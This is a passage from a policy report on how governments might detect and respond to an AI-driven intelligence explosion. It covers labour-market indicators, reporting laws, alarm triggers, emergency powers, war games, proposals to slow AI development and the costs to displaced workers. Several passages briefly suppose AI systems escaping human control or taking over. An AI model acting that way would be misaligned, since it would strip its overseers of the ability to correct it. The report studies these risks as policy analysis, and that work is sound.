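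Employment figures may then give no warning. In one version of the model, all 12 specialists keep their jobs while AI systems slowly get better at coordinating with each other. When the AI's coordination score reaches 0.8521, firms made up only of AI undercut the human firms and all 12 specialists lose their jobs at once. A government that watches only the unemployment rate would get no notice of this. It would get some notice in another version, where AI gradually replaces people within mixed firms.

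Imas concludes that wages will probably move before employment, and that economists should track how well AI agents work together. The model shows why small gains in coordination could matter so much. For a coordination score *y* below 1, the size at which a firm is most productive per worker is:

best size = 1.75 / (1 − y) − 1

The best firm size is 6 workers at a score of 0.75, about 16 at 0.90, and about 57 at 0.97. Above 1, firm size has no limit, and a single firm could take over a market. Today's agents are well short of that level. In one set of benchmarks that Imas and colleagues cite, groups of AI agents failed on 41% to 87% of tasks because they misunderstood each other, lost information when handing over work, or did not check the work properly.

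The model presents scenarios rather than a forecast, and Imas and colleagues admit that their formula for firm size is somewhat ad hoc. The evidence that wages move first is also thin. 新智元 reports that entry-level employment in affected occupations has fallen by between 7.7% and 19%, while starting pay has fallen by 4.2%, so employment has fallen more than pay in those figures. Employers often find it easier to stop hiring than to cut pay. When they stop hiring juniors, average pay can even rise, because fewer low-paid workers are included in the average. Statistical agencies should therefore track the pay of new hires and the number of vacancies in each occupation.

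Governments also need to know what counts as a large change. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) provides reference points for the United States in 2030. In its modest scenario, AI raises unemployment by a tenth of a percentage point, too little to detect in monthly surveys. In its extreme scenario, the economy grows by 15% a year, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and nearly one in five workers in cognitive jobs is unemployed. Governments could set a trigger for economic measures well short of those extremes, for example at a fall of three percentage points in labour's share within a year.

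Economic signs of the transition are likely to come late. An AI company could speed up its own research several times over before its products affected wages, so economic data cannot replace data from inside the companies.

### What companies must already report

Three sets of rules require developers to report some information about the AI they use internally: California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Developers sign the EU code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The New York law takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

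| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Internal use** | A summary of catastrophic-risk assessments every three months | The same | A general description of the company's safety process |
| **Serious incidents** | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Reports at any stage of a model's life |
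| **Main weakness** | No register of the companies it covers | No protection for whistleblowers | Detailed reports only when a model goes on the market |

Developers send the California summaries to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). They can propose a different reasonable schedule for submitting them, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. When developers release a model, they must publish more detail, including the results of their risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part (Mayer Brown, 2025). This duty does not apply to a model that a developer keeps entirely in-house.

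*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three weaknesses that all these rules share to some degree, including gaps in scope and timing. The two state laws require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word. Models can also change substantially between reports. A company might assess a model in January, then train it on the company's own code and connect it to new tools throughout February. If the company judges each change to be minor, it need not report any of them until the next quarterly summary, by which time the model may be far more capable.

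The third is verification. State officials receive summaries without the underlying data and have no independent way to check them. By comparison, US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data. One federal bill would let officials demand code and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask.

The most serious omission in these laws for detecting an intelligence explosion is that they require developers to report on catastrophic risk but not on the pace of research. The California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53 describes catastrophic risks as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and notes that the bill sets no specific standards for what developers disclose. A company could therefore comply without disclosing how much of its research is done by AI or how quickly its models are improving.

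In their September paper on the intelligence explosion, Chan and colleagues propose that governments require companies to report standard indicators, including how each company divides its R&D spending between human researchers, compute for experiments, and compute for AI that does research. Those figures would help economists estimate *r*, the returns to research effort, much more accurately. Governments could also have independent experts test a system before a company starts using it internally, or place auditors inside the company.

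Companies will object that such data would reveal their strategy. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies report confidentially, perhaps with only industry-wide totals passed on. Totals would protect secrets, but they could hide a single company pulling ahead, which is what a government most needs to see. At least one public body should therefore see each company's own figures.

### Setting a trigger

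Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will begin in the next year. They have an indicator that raises an alarm in 80% of cases where one is beginning, and in 10% of cases where none is. Out of 100 cases, 20 would involve a real explosion, and the indicator would catch 16 of them. It would also raise a false alarm in 8 of the other 80. An alarm would be right 16 times out of 24, so it raises the probability from 20% to 67%. Four of the 76 cases with no alarm would involve a real explosion, so the absence of an alarm lowers the probability to about 5%.

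Whether officials should act depends on how much harm a mistake would do. If acting early does 1 unit of harm, whether or not the explosion comes, and acting too late does 10, then officials should act early whenever the probability of the explosion is above 10%. They should act on the alarm and wait if there is none. This policy does 0.64 units of harm on average, of which 0.24 comes from acting on alarms and 0.40 from explosions that the indicator misses. Always acting early would do 1 unit of harm, and always waiting would do 2.

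An indicator that misses too many explosions is useless, because officials should act whether or not it raises an alarm. If it caught only half of them, the probability of an explosion would still be 12% when there was no alarm, which is high enough to justify acting. With these costs, the indicator has to catch at least 60% of explosions before the absence of an alarm is a good reason to wait.

When an indicator can trigger restrictions, companies have a reason to game it so that it stays below the trigger level. If the indicator is the share of work that AI completes without detailed supervision, a manager could have employees approve each step without reading it. The reported share would fall even though the work was just as automated. Auditors can counter this by checking a random sample of the work, and governments can change some of the measures each year so that companies cannot prepare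 for all of them.

The longer an indicator is in use, the more likely it is to give at least one false alarm. An indicator with a 10% chance of a false alarm each quarter has a 72% chance of at least one within three years, if the quarters are independent. Officials who have prepared for an intelligence explosion that never came may ignore the next alarm.

Requiring two indicators to agree before taking some measures would help. With two indicators like the one above, an alarm from both raises the probability to 94%, while an alarm from only one leaves it at 31%. At 31%, officials should take measures for which acting too late would do ten times as much harm as acting too early. If acting too late would do only twice as much harm, they should wait until the probability exceeds about 33%. Officials could therefore bring in extra auditors after one alarm and restrict research after a second.

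These figures assume that errors in the two indicators are independent. Errors in two numbers from the same company probably are not, because one misleading report could distort both. It would be better to pair a company's own figures with an outside estimate, such as one of how the company divides its computing power between training models and running them.

A trigger also has to leave enough time for the response. Forethought's *Project Ideas* includes a proposal for a constitutional convention that would meet when AI reached an agreed level and decide how to handle the rest of the intelligence explosion. It would have about 1,000 participants, drawn from nations in proportion to population, and its first round would last a year. If AI progress became ten times as fast within about a year and a half, the first round would take two thirds of that time. The trigger would therefore have to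 come well before AI took over all AI research.

### Response plans and temporary powers

A trigger is of little use without a plan that specifies who must act, what they may do and how soon. For example, a plan might apply when any company reports that AI completes more than half of its research with only high-level supervision, and an outside estimate shows that progress has doubled in speed. Within a day, auditors would enter the company. Within three days, ministers would meet to decide which emergency measures to use, and within two weeks they would report to the legislature. In August 2026, AI completed 26% of Anthropic's research with only high-level supervision, by the company's own measure.

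Chan and colleagues recommend separate plans for large labour-market effects, international instability and loss of control over AI. These need different people and powers. A labour ministry can expand benefits without technical knowledge of AI, whereas a team dealing with an escaped AI system would need to reach data-centre operators within hours. A plan can also list which legal delays officials may shorten, such as the 15 days' public notice required before the US Food and Drug Administration could hold its vaccine meeting.

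Some of these actions need legal powers that governments do not normally have. A legislature can delegate these powers in advance, so that they take effect only after the trigger and expire on a fixed date. This saves weeks of debate in a crisis, but it risks letting officials keep powers they no longer need.

An expiry date on emergency powers is weak protection if the people who hold the powers can renew them. Under the US National Emergencies Act, a declared emergency ends after a year unless the president extends it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents were still renewing it more than 40 years later. South Africa's constitution gives the decision to the legislature. A state of emergency there ends after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension, of up to three months, needs a simple majority, and any further extension needs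 60% of the members.

The South African model suits AI emergencies better, with one change. Because conditions could shift quickly, officials should have to show at each renewal that the indicators still meet the trigger. The body that declares that the trigger has been met should also be separate from the one that gains emergency powers. Otherwise a government could exaggerate an alarm to get powers it already wanted, including the power to hold back every company except a favoured one.

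Automatic measures would prevent delay, but they should be cheap and easy to reverse, such as sending in auditors. An official or a court should decide whether to halt a company's research, because a halt triggered by one bad measurement could cost billions.

### Rehearsing the response

Plans often have flaws that nobody notices on paper. Two departments may each expect the other to act, or a minister may not know that a power exists. Chan and colleagues therefore recommend war games that simulate an intelligence explosion, and cite Intelligence Rising, the AI 2027 exercise and the *Infinite Potential* series from RAND, a US research organisation, as existing examples.

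In the simulation game Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies that invest in research, make agreements and respond to crises over several simulated years. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes patterns from 43 games over four years. Races between teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements, but these were hard to maintain, and weak cybersecurity or a sudden crisis could change who was ahead. The patterns come from observations by the facilitators, who also helped to decide what happened in the games.

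In the AI 2027 exercise, players take roles such as the US president, a leading AI company, China and the AI systems themselves. Its designers ran about 25 of these exercises while writing the AI 2027 scenario. The games helped shape the scenario, so a game that plays out similarly is not independent evidence that the scenario is likely.

RAND's series of games has a narrower purpose. Players act as senior US officials responding to a sudden AI crisis, such as a surprise in cyberspace. In an earlier scenario about a machine uprising, the right response depended heavily on whether a foreign state or an uncontrolled AI was behind the attack, and the players could not quickly tell. Governments can act on this finding by improving their ability to identify attackers before a crisis.

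These games can't show how likely an outcome is, because the groups are small, the players are often people who already worry about AI, and nobody can lose a real job or election. The games are much better at revealing missing phone numbers, unclear authority and slow decisions. A useful rehearsal would put office-holders in their own roles, give them realistic, ambiguous data, and time how long they take to act.

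Exercises do little good if governments don't act on the lessons. In 2016 British officials spent three days rehearsing an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and the official report concluded that the country's plans could not cope with a severe one. Much of the recommended work was unfinished when Covid-19 arrived. Governments can also be slow to respond to clear alarms. The World Health Organization declared its highest level of emergency on January 30, 2020, but many governments took few strong measures until March. Each recommendation from an exercise should have a named official, a deadline and a budget, and the legislature should check progress.

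### AI tools in public offices

Governments could also use AI to speed up their work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* proposes tools that help people reach agreements, form accurate beliefs and compare decisions, and urges governments to remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using advanced AI. Civil servants need to start early, because security approval, procurement and training take time, and a ministry that first tries such tools during a crisis will not know which answers to trust.

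The evidence that AI saves officials time is modest so far. The UK's Government Digital Service (2025) gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants for three months, and they reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. But people are poor judges of their own time savings. A separate trial at the Department for Business and Trade also found no firm evidence that such savings made staff more productive. Both trials used tools much weaker than today's.

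Faster drafting would not shorten the other steps in making a regulation, such as consultation and approval. Consultation lets people object to a bad rule, so officials should shorten it only for measures that expire soon.

Governments that use AI tools face the oversight gap too. An official who approves an AI-written briefing without understanding it provides no real check, and if many ministries use the same model, they may all make the same mistake. Departments should keep some staff who can do the work without AI, and compare advice from models made by different companies. Governments need stronger safeguards than these against deliberate misuse of their AI, which someone could use to seize power.

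### Keeping public debate reliable

Governments cannot act on a warning for long if the public does not believe it. AI could make it harder to convince the public by producing many persuasive but false arguments, or easier by helping people check what they read.

Conversational AI is already persuasive. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 was given basic facts about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was more persuasive than a human debater in 64% of the cases where the two were not equally persuasive. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive.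 The methods that increased persuasion also made the models' claims less accurate.

The same ability can correct false beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had 2,190 people each discuss a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4. Their belief fell by about 20% on average and was still lower two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 99.2% of them true.

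Attaching AI fact-checks to the news works less well. *Fact-Checking Information from Large Language Models Can Decrease Headline Discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) found that a model correctly identified 90% of false headlines, but its verdicts did not make readers significantly better at telling true headlines from false ones. Fact-checks by people did. Readers believed true headlines less when the model wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

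The models used in all of these experiments are now old, so the persuasion and accuracy figures probably understate what current systems can do. Most participants also agreed to read or talk at length, which few people do with political messages in ordinary life. The results still suggest that governments should not rely on automated labels to defend public debate. When officials warn about AI, they should publish as much of the underlying data as security allows and ask independent experts to explain it.

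Even without deception, institutions can receive more material than they can read. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has already had to change its rules for this reason. Its programme committee says in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. For the 2027 conference, nobody may submit more than five papers. Submissions are public and named, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

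The previous two STOC conferences drew about 800 submissions, and by November 2026 the public list for 2027 showed 1,665. The new rules therefore did not stop the surge in submissions, but they give reviewers a quick way to see whether an author understands a paper. A planning office or regulator that receives thousands of AI-written comments could similarly ask for a short conversation with anyone whose comment might change its decision. It would have to be more careful than STOC, which can call its rules experimental and drop them the next year, because a public office has to hear people who cannot make a video or who have good reason not to give their names.

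## Slowing AI development to give society time

Besides learning to react faster, governments can slow AI development to give themselves more time to react. In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI research at all the leading companies together. Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the first signatories came from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter later reached 1,171 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist.

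The letter calls for the option to slow down AI development, because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It does not call for a slowdown yet. "Pacing" has since become the usual word for controlling when AI reaches a given level of ability.

Pacing means slowing AI development so that defenders and legislators have longer to respond. Leicht (2026) points out in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that this differs from safety regulation, since a government could do it without setting any safety standard. Leicht expects politicians to try pacing soon, and to do something crude, such as closing a laboratory, if nobody has worked out a better method by then.

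### Conditions on release

The mildest approach is to restrict the release of finished models but not research. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for advanced models to be rigorously tested, as cars, aircraft and drugs are. He wanted the government to block or reverse the release of any model that failed, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

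Members of the US Congress have since put forward three proposals, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up tests for advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the main differences.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) |
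|---|---|---|---|
| **Main sponsors** | Rep. Lori Trahan | Sen. Adam Schiff | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy |
| **Who tests models** | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| **Conditions on release** | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval for each advanced model | Government safety standards |
| **Direct limits on pace** | None | None | The regulator may set them |

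Rules about release do little to slow an intelligence explosion, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one. The SAFE AI Act would therefore require tests before a company uses a model internally. It would also let CAISI, the government's centre for AI testing, limit how fast a company's models improve and require a minimum level of human oversight. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

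The draft's main weakness is its timetable. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a company's work almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not start for 18 months. If a new generation of models arrived every six months, three would arrive before those measures began.

### A compulsory wait between generations

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) goes beyond conditions on release and proposes legislation with five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier. He opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, because he thinks developers can build AI safely and authoritarian states must not build it first.

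The speed limit is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which the company could not use it to improve future frontier models. A government agency could later make the wait much longer. The purpose is to distinguish routine uses of AI in research, such as writing code to filter data, from a model building its successor without any human understanding of the process.

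Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day version, which could get longer over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It has also delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh's *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026). In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calls the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Even if six more model generations remain before AI escapes human control, and all progress stops during each wait, the company would gain only 84 days. He thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop, whatever its rivals do.

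A wait of fixed length slows AI development relatively little at today's pace, but more as research speeds up. Suppose a generation of AI is the progress made in six months, or 182 days, at today's pace. If all research stops during a 75-day wait, the generation takes 257 days, or 1.4 times as long. If research runs ten times faster, the same wait stretches a generation from 18 days to 93, or about five times as long.

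But under Amodei's rule, staff could continue their research with the previous model during the wait. Suppose each model makes research twice as fast as the one before, and each generation takes twice as much work, so that without a wait every generation takes equally long. At today's pace, the company would work at half speed during the 75-day wait and complete 37.5 days' worth of research. It would then need another 144.5 days with the new model, for a total of about 220. At ten times the pace, it would train models faster than it could put them to use, so it would always work with models one or two generations old. A generation would then take about 49 days.

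| Speed of research | No wait | 75-day wait, all research stops | 75-day wait, older models still in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's pace | 182 days | 257 days (1.4 times) | 220 days (1.2 times) |
| Ten times faster | 18 days | 93 days (5 times) | 49 days (2.7 times) |

The gain also depends on how much each new model speeds up research. If a new model speeds it up by only 10%, a 75-day wait at today's pace delays the next generation by a week. With models that double the speed, Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay each generation by seven days, so Häggström's 84 days would fall to 42.

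In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a longer wait, in which companies would use only models at least nine months old for AI research. They work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario.

### Caps on research and capability

A government could also limit progress directly by capping how much AI capabilities may increase in a given period. Chan and colleagues list this among the options policymakers should consider, and the SAFE AI Act would allow it. But capabilities are hard to measure because test scores are unreliable.

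Computing power is relatively easy to measure, so one way to slow AI development is to limit how much of it companies use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose capping this use at 15% of each company's compute, with the rest going to purposes such as serving customers and safety research. In their example, a company without limits spends 64% of its compute on making AI more capable, so the cap would cut that share by about three quarters. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

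A cap on research compute slows AI research at once, while a required wait before using new models in research matters more later, when AI does most of the research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) ideally favors using both. Under SB 27, a bill introduced in California in December 2026, companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research would face both from April 2027. The bill does not yet specify the level of the cap or the length of the wait.

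In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write that the bill could gain society a year or so if all goes well. They support the bill and have advised one of its co-sponsors, but also describe serious loopholes. The bill's waiting period does not cover models trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations. Algorithms are improving so fast that a new model below that limit can probably outperform a larger one from several months earlier, so a company could do its research with small new models. It could also leave research to start-ups that the bill does not cover, then benefit from their results. Independent checks on how companies use their compute would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins.

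Monitoring of computing power should come before limits on AI development, because a company can get round almost any limit if it has computing power that nobody monitors. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) therefore proposes that companies start by reporting how they use their computing power and let outside auditors verify the reports. Dean and Larsen (2026) warn in the full version of their proposal that staff could still mislabel capabilities research.

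Lifland and colleagues would eventually replace these limits with a maximum level of risk, which outside assessors would estimate. A company with a safe method could then move faster than one without. Their example is a limit of a 1% risk per month of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. A company that stayed at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11%. Nobody can yet estimate such risks precisely enough to enforce a limit of 1% rather than 3%.

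### Plan A: a delay until 2040

The AI Futures Project's main proposal is an international delay of about ten years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) announced it in July as *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. They recommend this plan but do not expect governments to follow it.

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* starts its case for such a long delay with the race between companies. It says that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, that none will have much of a lead, and that none will slow down alone. If the race continues, it argues, humans will probably lose control, and even if the companies align their systems, a tiny group of people will control the world's only superintelligence.

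The scenario, which *Executive summary: AI 2040 (Plan A)* condenses, has six main steps:

1. **Agreement.** In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, and other countries join them.
2. **Declaration.** Each country declares its computing infrastructure. Chip makers sell only to licensed customers, and inspectors trace existing chips through sales records.
3. **Pause.** The whole world stops training new models while governments negotiate. Data centres can still run existing ones.
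4. **Open research.** Training resumes slowly, and all frontier companies must publish their algorithms and provide access to their models. Dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.
5. **Reversibility.** The United States and China each keep the ability to destroy the other's AI computing power, so that either can stop a rival that breaks the agreement.
6. **Compensation.** The United States pays its citizens a dividend as unemployment rises.

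Even with this slowdown, change would feel extremely fast. In the scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans have paid work.

Plan A depends on several large assumptions. Above all, two governments that deeply distrust each other must accept invasive monitoring of their most strategic technology, as *ai 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* points out. In a comment on Kokotajlo and colleagues' announcement, Tóth Csaba adds that American leaders would have to believe in a race to superintelligence by about 2028. They would also have to leave AI in private hands, even though taking over the companies might be more popular.

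The plan also assumes that nobody can build superintelligence with the chips that inspectors miss. The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that inspectors could find 98.5% of existing chips, which would leave 150,000 of every ten million unaccounted for. Open research makes the missing chips more dangerous, because a secret project could use every algorithm that other projects publish.

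*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the agreement explains in detail how the United States and China would monitor and threaten each other, but says little about how they would make decisions together. The scenario puts Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each country could more easily destroy the other's computing power. *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* argues that this vulnerability could tempt a country to seize the data centres or strike first, and that the host countries may have their own views on the arrangement.

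The most serious objection is that if the agreement collapsed, an intelligence explosion could be much faster than one today. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* notes that the plan holds back software but lets the world's computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, so up to 10,000 times as much compute could be available after a collapse. Governments could reduce this danger by limiting chip production too, but they would then have less computing power for medicine, industry and safety research.

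*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a stricter alternative, with a draft treaty and a plan to introduce it in stages. The treaty would ban superintelligence until people could develop it safely, which might take decades. The longer such a ban lasts, the more time a secret project has to succeed.

### What to do with the time

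Slowing AI development helps only if people use the extra time to prepare. A country that gains a year and spends it arguing faces the same danger a year later, possibly with more computing power in the world. The value of a delay also depends on whether it is long enough to finish the necessary preparations.

A 75-day wait could help with software security. If research ran ten times faster, new models would arrive every 18 days. Organisations typically take 43 days to patch a flaw fully, so they would still be fixing the flaws one model had found when the next appeared. With the wait, and with older models still in use, they would have about 49 days. That would be barely enough time for patching, and it would not help with a vaccine that takes a year or a treaty that takes several.

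A compute cap might give society an extra year, which is long enough to train officials and, if good records exist, to build a payment system. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to set up a more lasting arrangement, such as Plan A. In their analysis of SB 27, Lifland and colleagues also suggest using the time for safety research and protections against concentration of power.

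Some of this work is easier late in the transition. Researchers can learn more about the dangers of advanced AI from a model that poses them than from a weaker one, so an extra month with such a model may be worth more than an extra month now. This is another reason to prefer limits that tighten as research speeds up. But political work, such as negotiating a bargain to share power, has to come early.

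When governments limit AI development, they should publish a list of tasks to complete while the limit is in force, and check which remain unfinished before deciding whether to extend it. If little has been done after six months, an extension would probably achieve little too, unless someone first removes whatever is delaying the work.

### The case against slowing down

If slowing AI development delays cures, people will die waiting for them. Amodei (2026) first called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, but the same essay says that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

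A rough calculation shows how much a delay must reduce the risk of catastrophe to save lives overall. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, postponing it by a year would mean 30 million more deaths. A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill more than 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, a year's delay would therefore save more lives than it lost if it reduced the chance of such a catastrophe by more than about 0.4 percentage points.

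That threshold is easy to meet for anyone who thinks the risk is 10%, but impossible for anyone who thinks delay does not reduce the risk at all. Delay may also lead to fewer than 30 million deaths, because hospitals and drug companies could keep using existing models while the development of new ones slowed, and clinical trials would take time anyway. A compute cap could speed up some benefits, since companies would have more computing power left for customers.

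Slowing down could increase the risk if it lets less careful developers take the lead. Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the United States can slow down without losing its lead because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because the American models that Chinese companies could learn from or steal would be less advanced.

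This reply works better for short waits than for strict caps. If American companies used only 15% of the country's AI compute for capabilities research, they would still have 1.35 times China's entire supply. But China could pool all its compute for research, a possibility that Parrack considers. It would then nearly match the American companies' combined research compute, and might have more than any one of them. An American cap should therefore be easy to relax, and the government would need good intelligence about Chinese projects to know when to relax it. A cap also makes export controls on chips more important.

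Chan and colleagues warn that a government with the power to slow AI could also abuse that power by exempting a favoured company. The danger is greatest where officials must judge each case, as they would under the MONITOR Act's licences or a limit based on estimated risk. A uniform wait gives officials less room for favouritism. An agency that can lengthen the wait should have to lengthen it for all companies at once and publish any exemption.

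The last objection is that the leading companies want rules that protect them from competitors. Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry has bent regulation to its own advantage. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Sceptics have also noticed that an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause came days after the company had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, according to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

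The best evidence for the charge is a bill that Anthropic drafted and privately circulated to lawmakers. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might even make dangerous models harder to block. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) that Amodei later admitted the bill's provisions for overriding state law were too broad. He promised that Anthropic would support waiting periods and federal rules that mainly set a minimum states could exceed.

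Whether a rule favours incumbents depends more on its design than on who proposes it. A waiting period that applies only to models that advance the frontier holds back the leaders and gives others a chance to catch up. A cap on the share of compute used for research could favour incumbents, because a challenger with few customers needs most of its compute for research. A 15% cap would therefore hurt it much more than an established company. SB 27 partly avoids this problem by exempting companies that spend less than $1 billion a year, but the exemption also creates a loophole.

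### How failure would show

A company or state could evade limits on AI by running a secret project on undeclared computing power. Warning signs would include chips that appear in sales records but not in any declared data centre, well-known researchers who stop publishing and do not say where they work, and a company releasing a model far better than its reported research could explain. Auditors can look for these signs within a country, but verification between rival states is much harder.

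Research could also move abroad. Governments should watch for new large data centres in countries without limits on AI development, and for researchers and start-ups moving there. If the best models increasingly come from those countries, the limits are mainly changing where research happens. The same can happen within a country if large companies shift work to smaller ones that are exempt, so regulators should ask who pays for the smaller companies' research and who uses the results.

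The most predictable way for a slowdown to fail is a sudden jump when its limits end. Leicht calls it a blunder to halt AI and then resume in a worse position. Companies may use the delay to buy chips and collect ideas they cannot yet test. If a company had been limited to using 15% of its compute for capabilities research and then returned to its earlier 64%, the compute for that research would more than quadruple overnight. If its total compute had doubled in the meantime, the increase would be more than eightfold.

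Regulators can anticipate this if they track how much computing power companies own as well as how they use it. They can then raise the cap gradually. If the cap rose by five percentage points a quarter, a company would take two and a half years to get from 15% back to 64%, and regulators could stop at any step if models began to improve faster than expected.

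## Protecting workers when jobs disappear quickly

Even if governments slow AI development, many people will have to compete with AI for work. By late 2026, AI had hurt workers in particular occupations but had little visible effect on national employment totals. US unemployment was still low in June, when *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank Brookings, reviewed the debate. Meta cut 8,000 jobs in May and cited AI as the reason, though critics accuse technology companies of blaming AI for cuts they needed anyway after hiring too many people.

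Call centres provide some of the clearest evidence of job losses. In *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs (2026) found that the world's call centres employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023, after more than ten years of growth. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries in the study, half of the workers who left found other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

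In the Philippines, however, contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the industry association cited in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). Both findings could be right. Companies in rich countries may be moving some work to the Philippines while they automate the rest, and the Philippine figure covers other outsourced office work as well as calls. It also comes from an association that wants its industry to look healthy.

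Some of the losses may fall on people whom companies never hired. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) found in US payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers, while older people in the same occupations had kept their jobs. But in *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) combined surveys of 25,000 workers in Denmark with official records and ruled out average effects on pay or hours of more than 1%. Both studies concern tools much weaker than today's, so they provide little evidence about the effects of current models.

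### Why speed matters

Losing a job costs much more when many other people lose theirs at the same time. In *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, Davis and von Wachter (2011) followed American men who lost steady jobs in mass layoffs. Men laid off when unemployment was below 6% lost the equivalent of 1.4 years of their previous earnings over the rest of their careers, while those laid off when it was above 8% lost 2.8 years' worth. For someone who had earned $60,000 a year, those losses would be $84,000 and $168,000.

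Most of the income people lose from a layoff is lost after they find work again. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) found that experienced workers in Pennsylvania still earned about 25% less than expected five or six years after a mass layoff. Their skills had suited their old employer, and the next one paid less for them. *Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) estimated that losing a job in a mass layoff at age 40 also shortens a man's life expectancy by 1 to 1.5 years.

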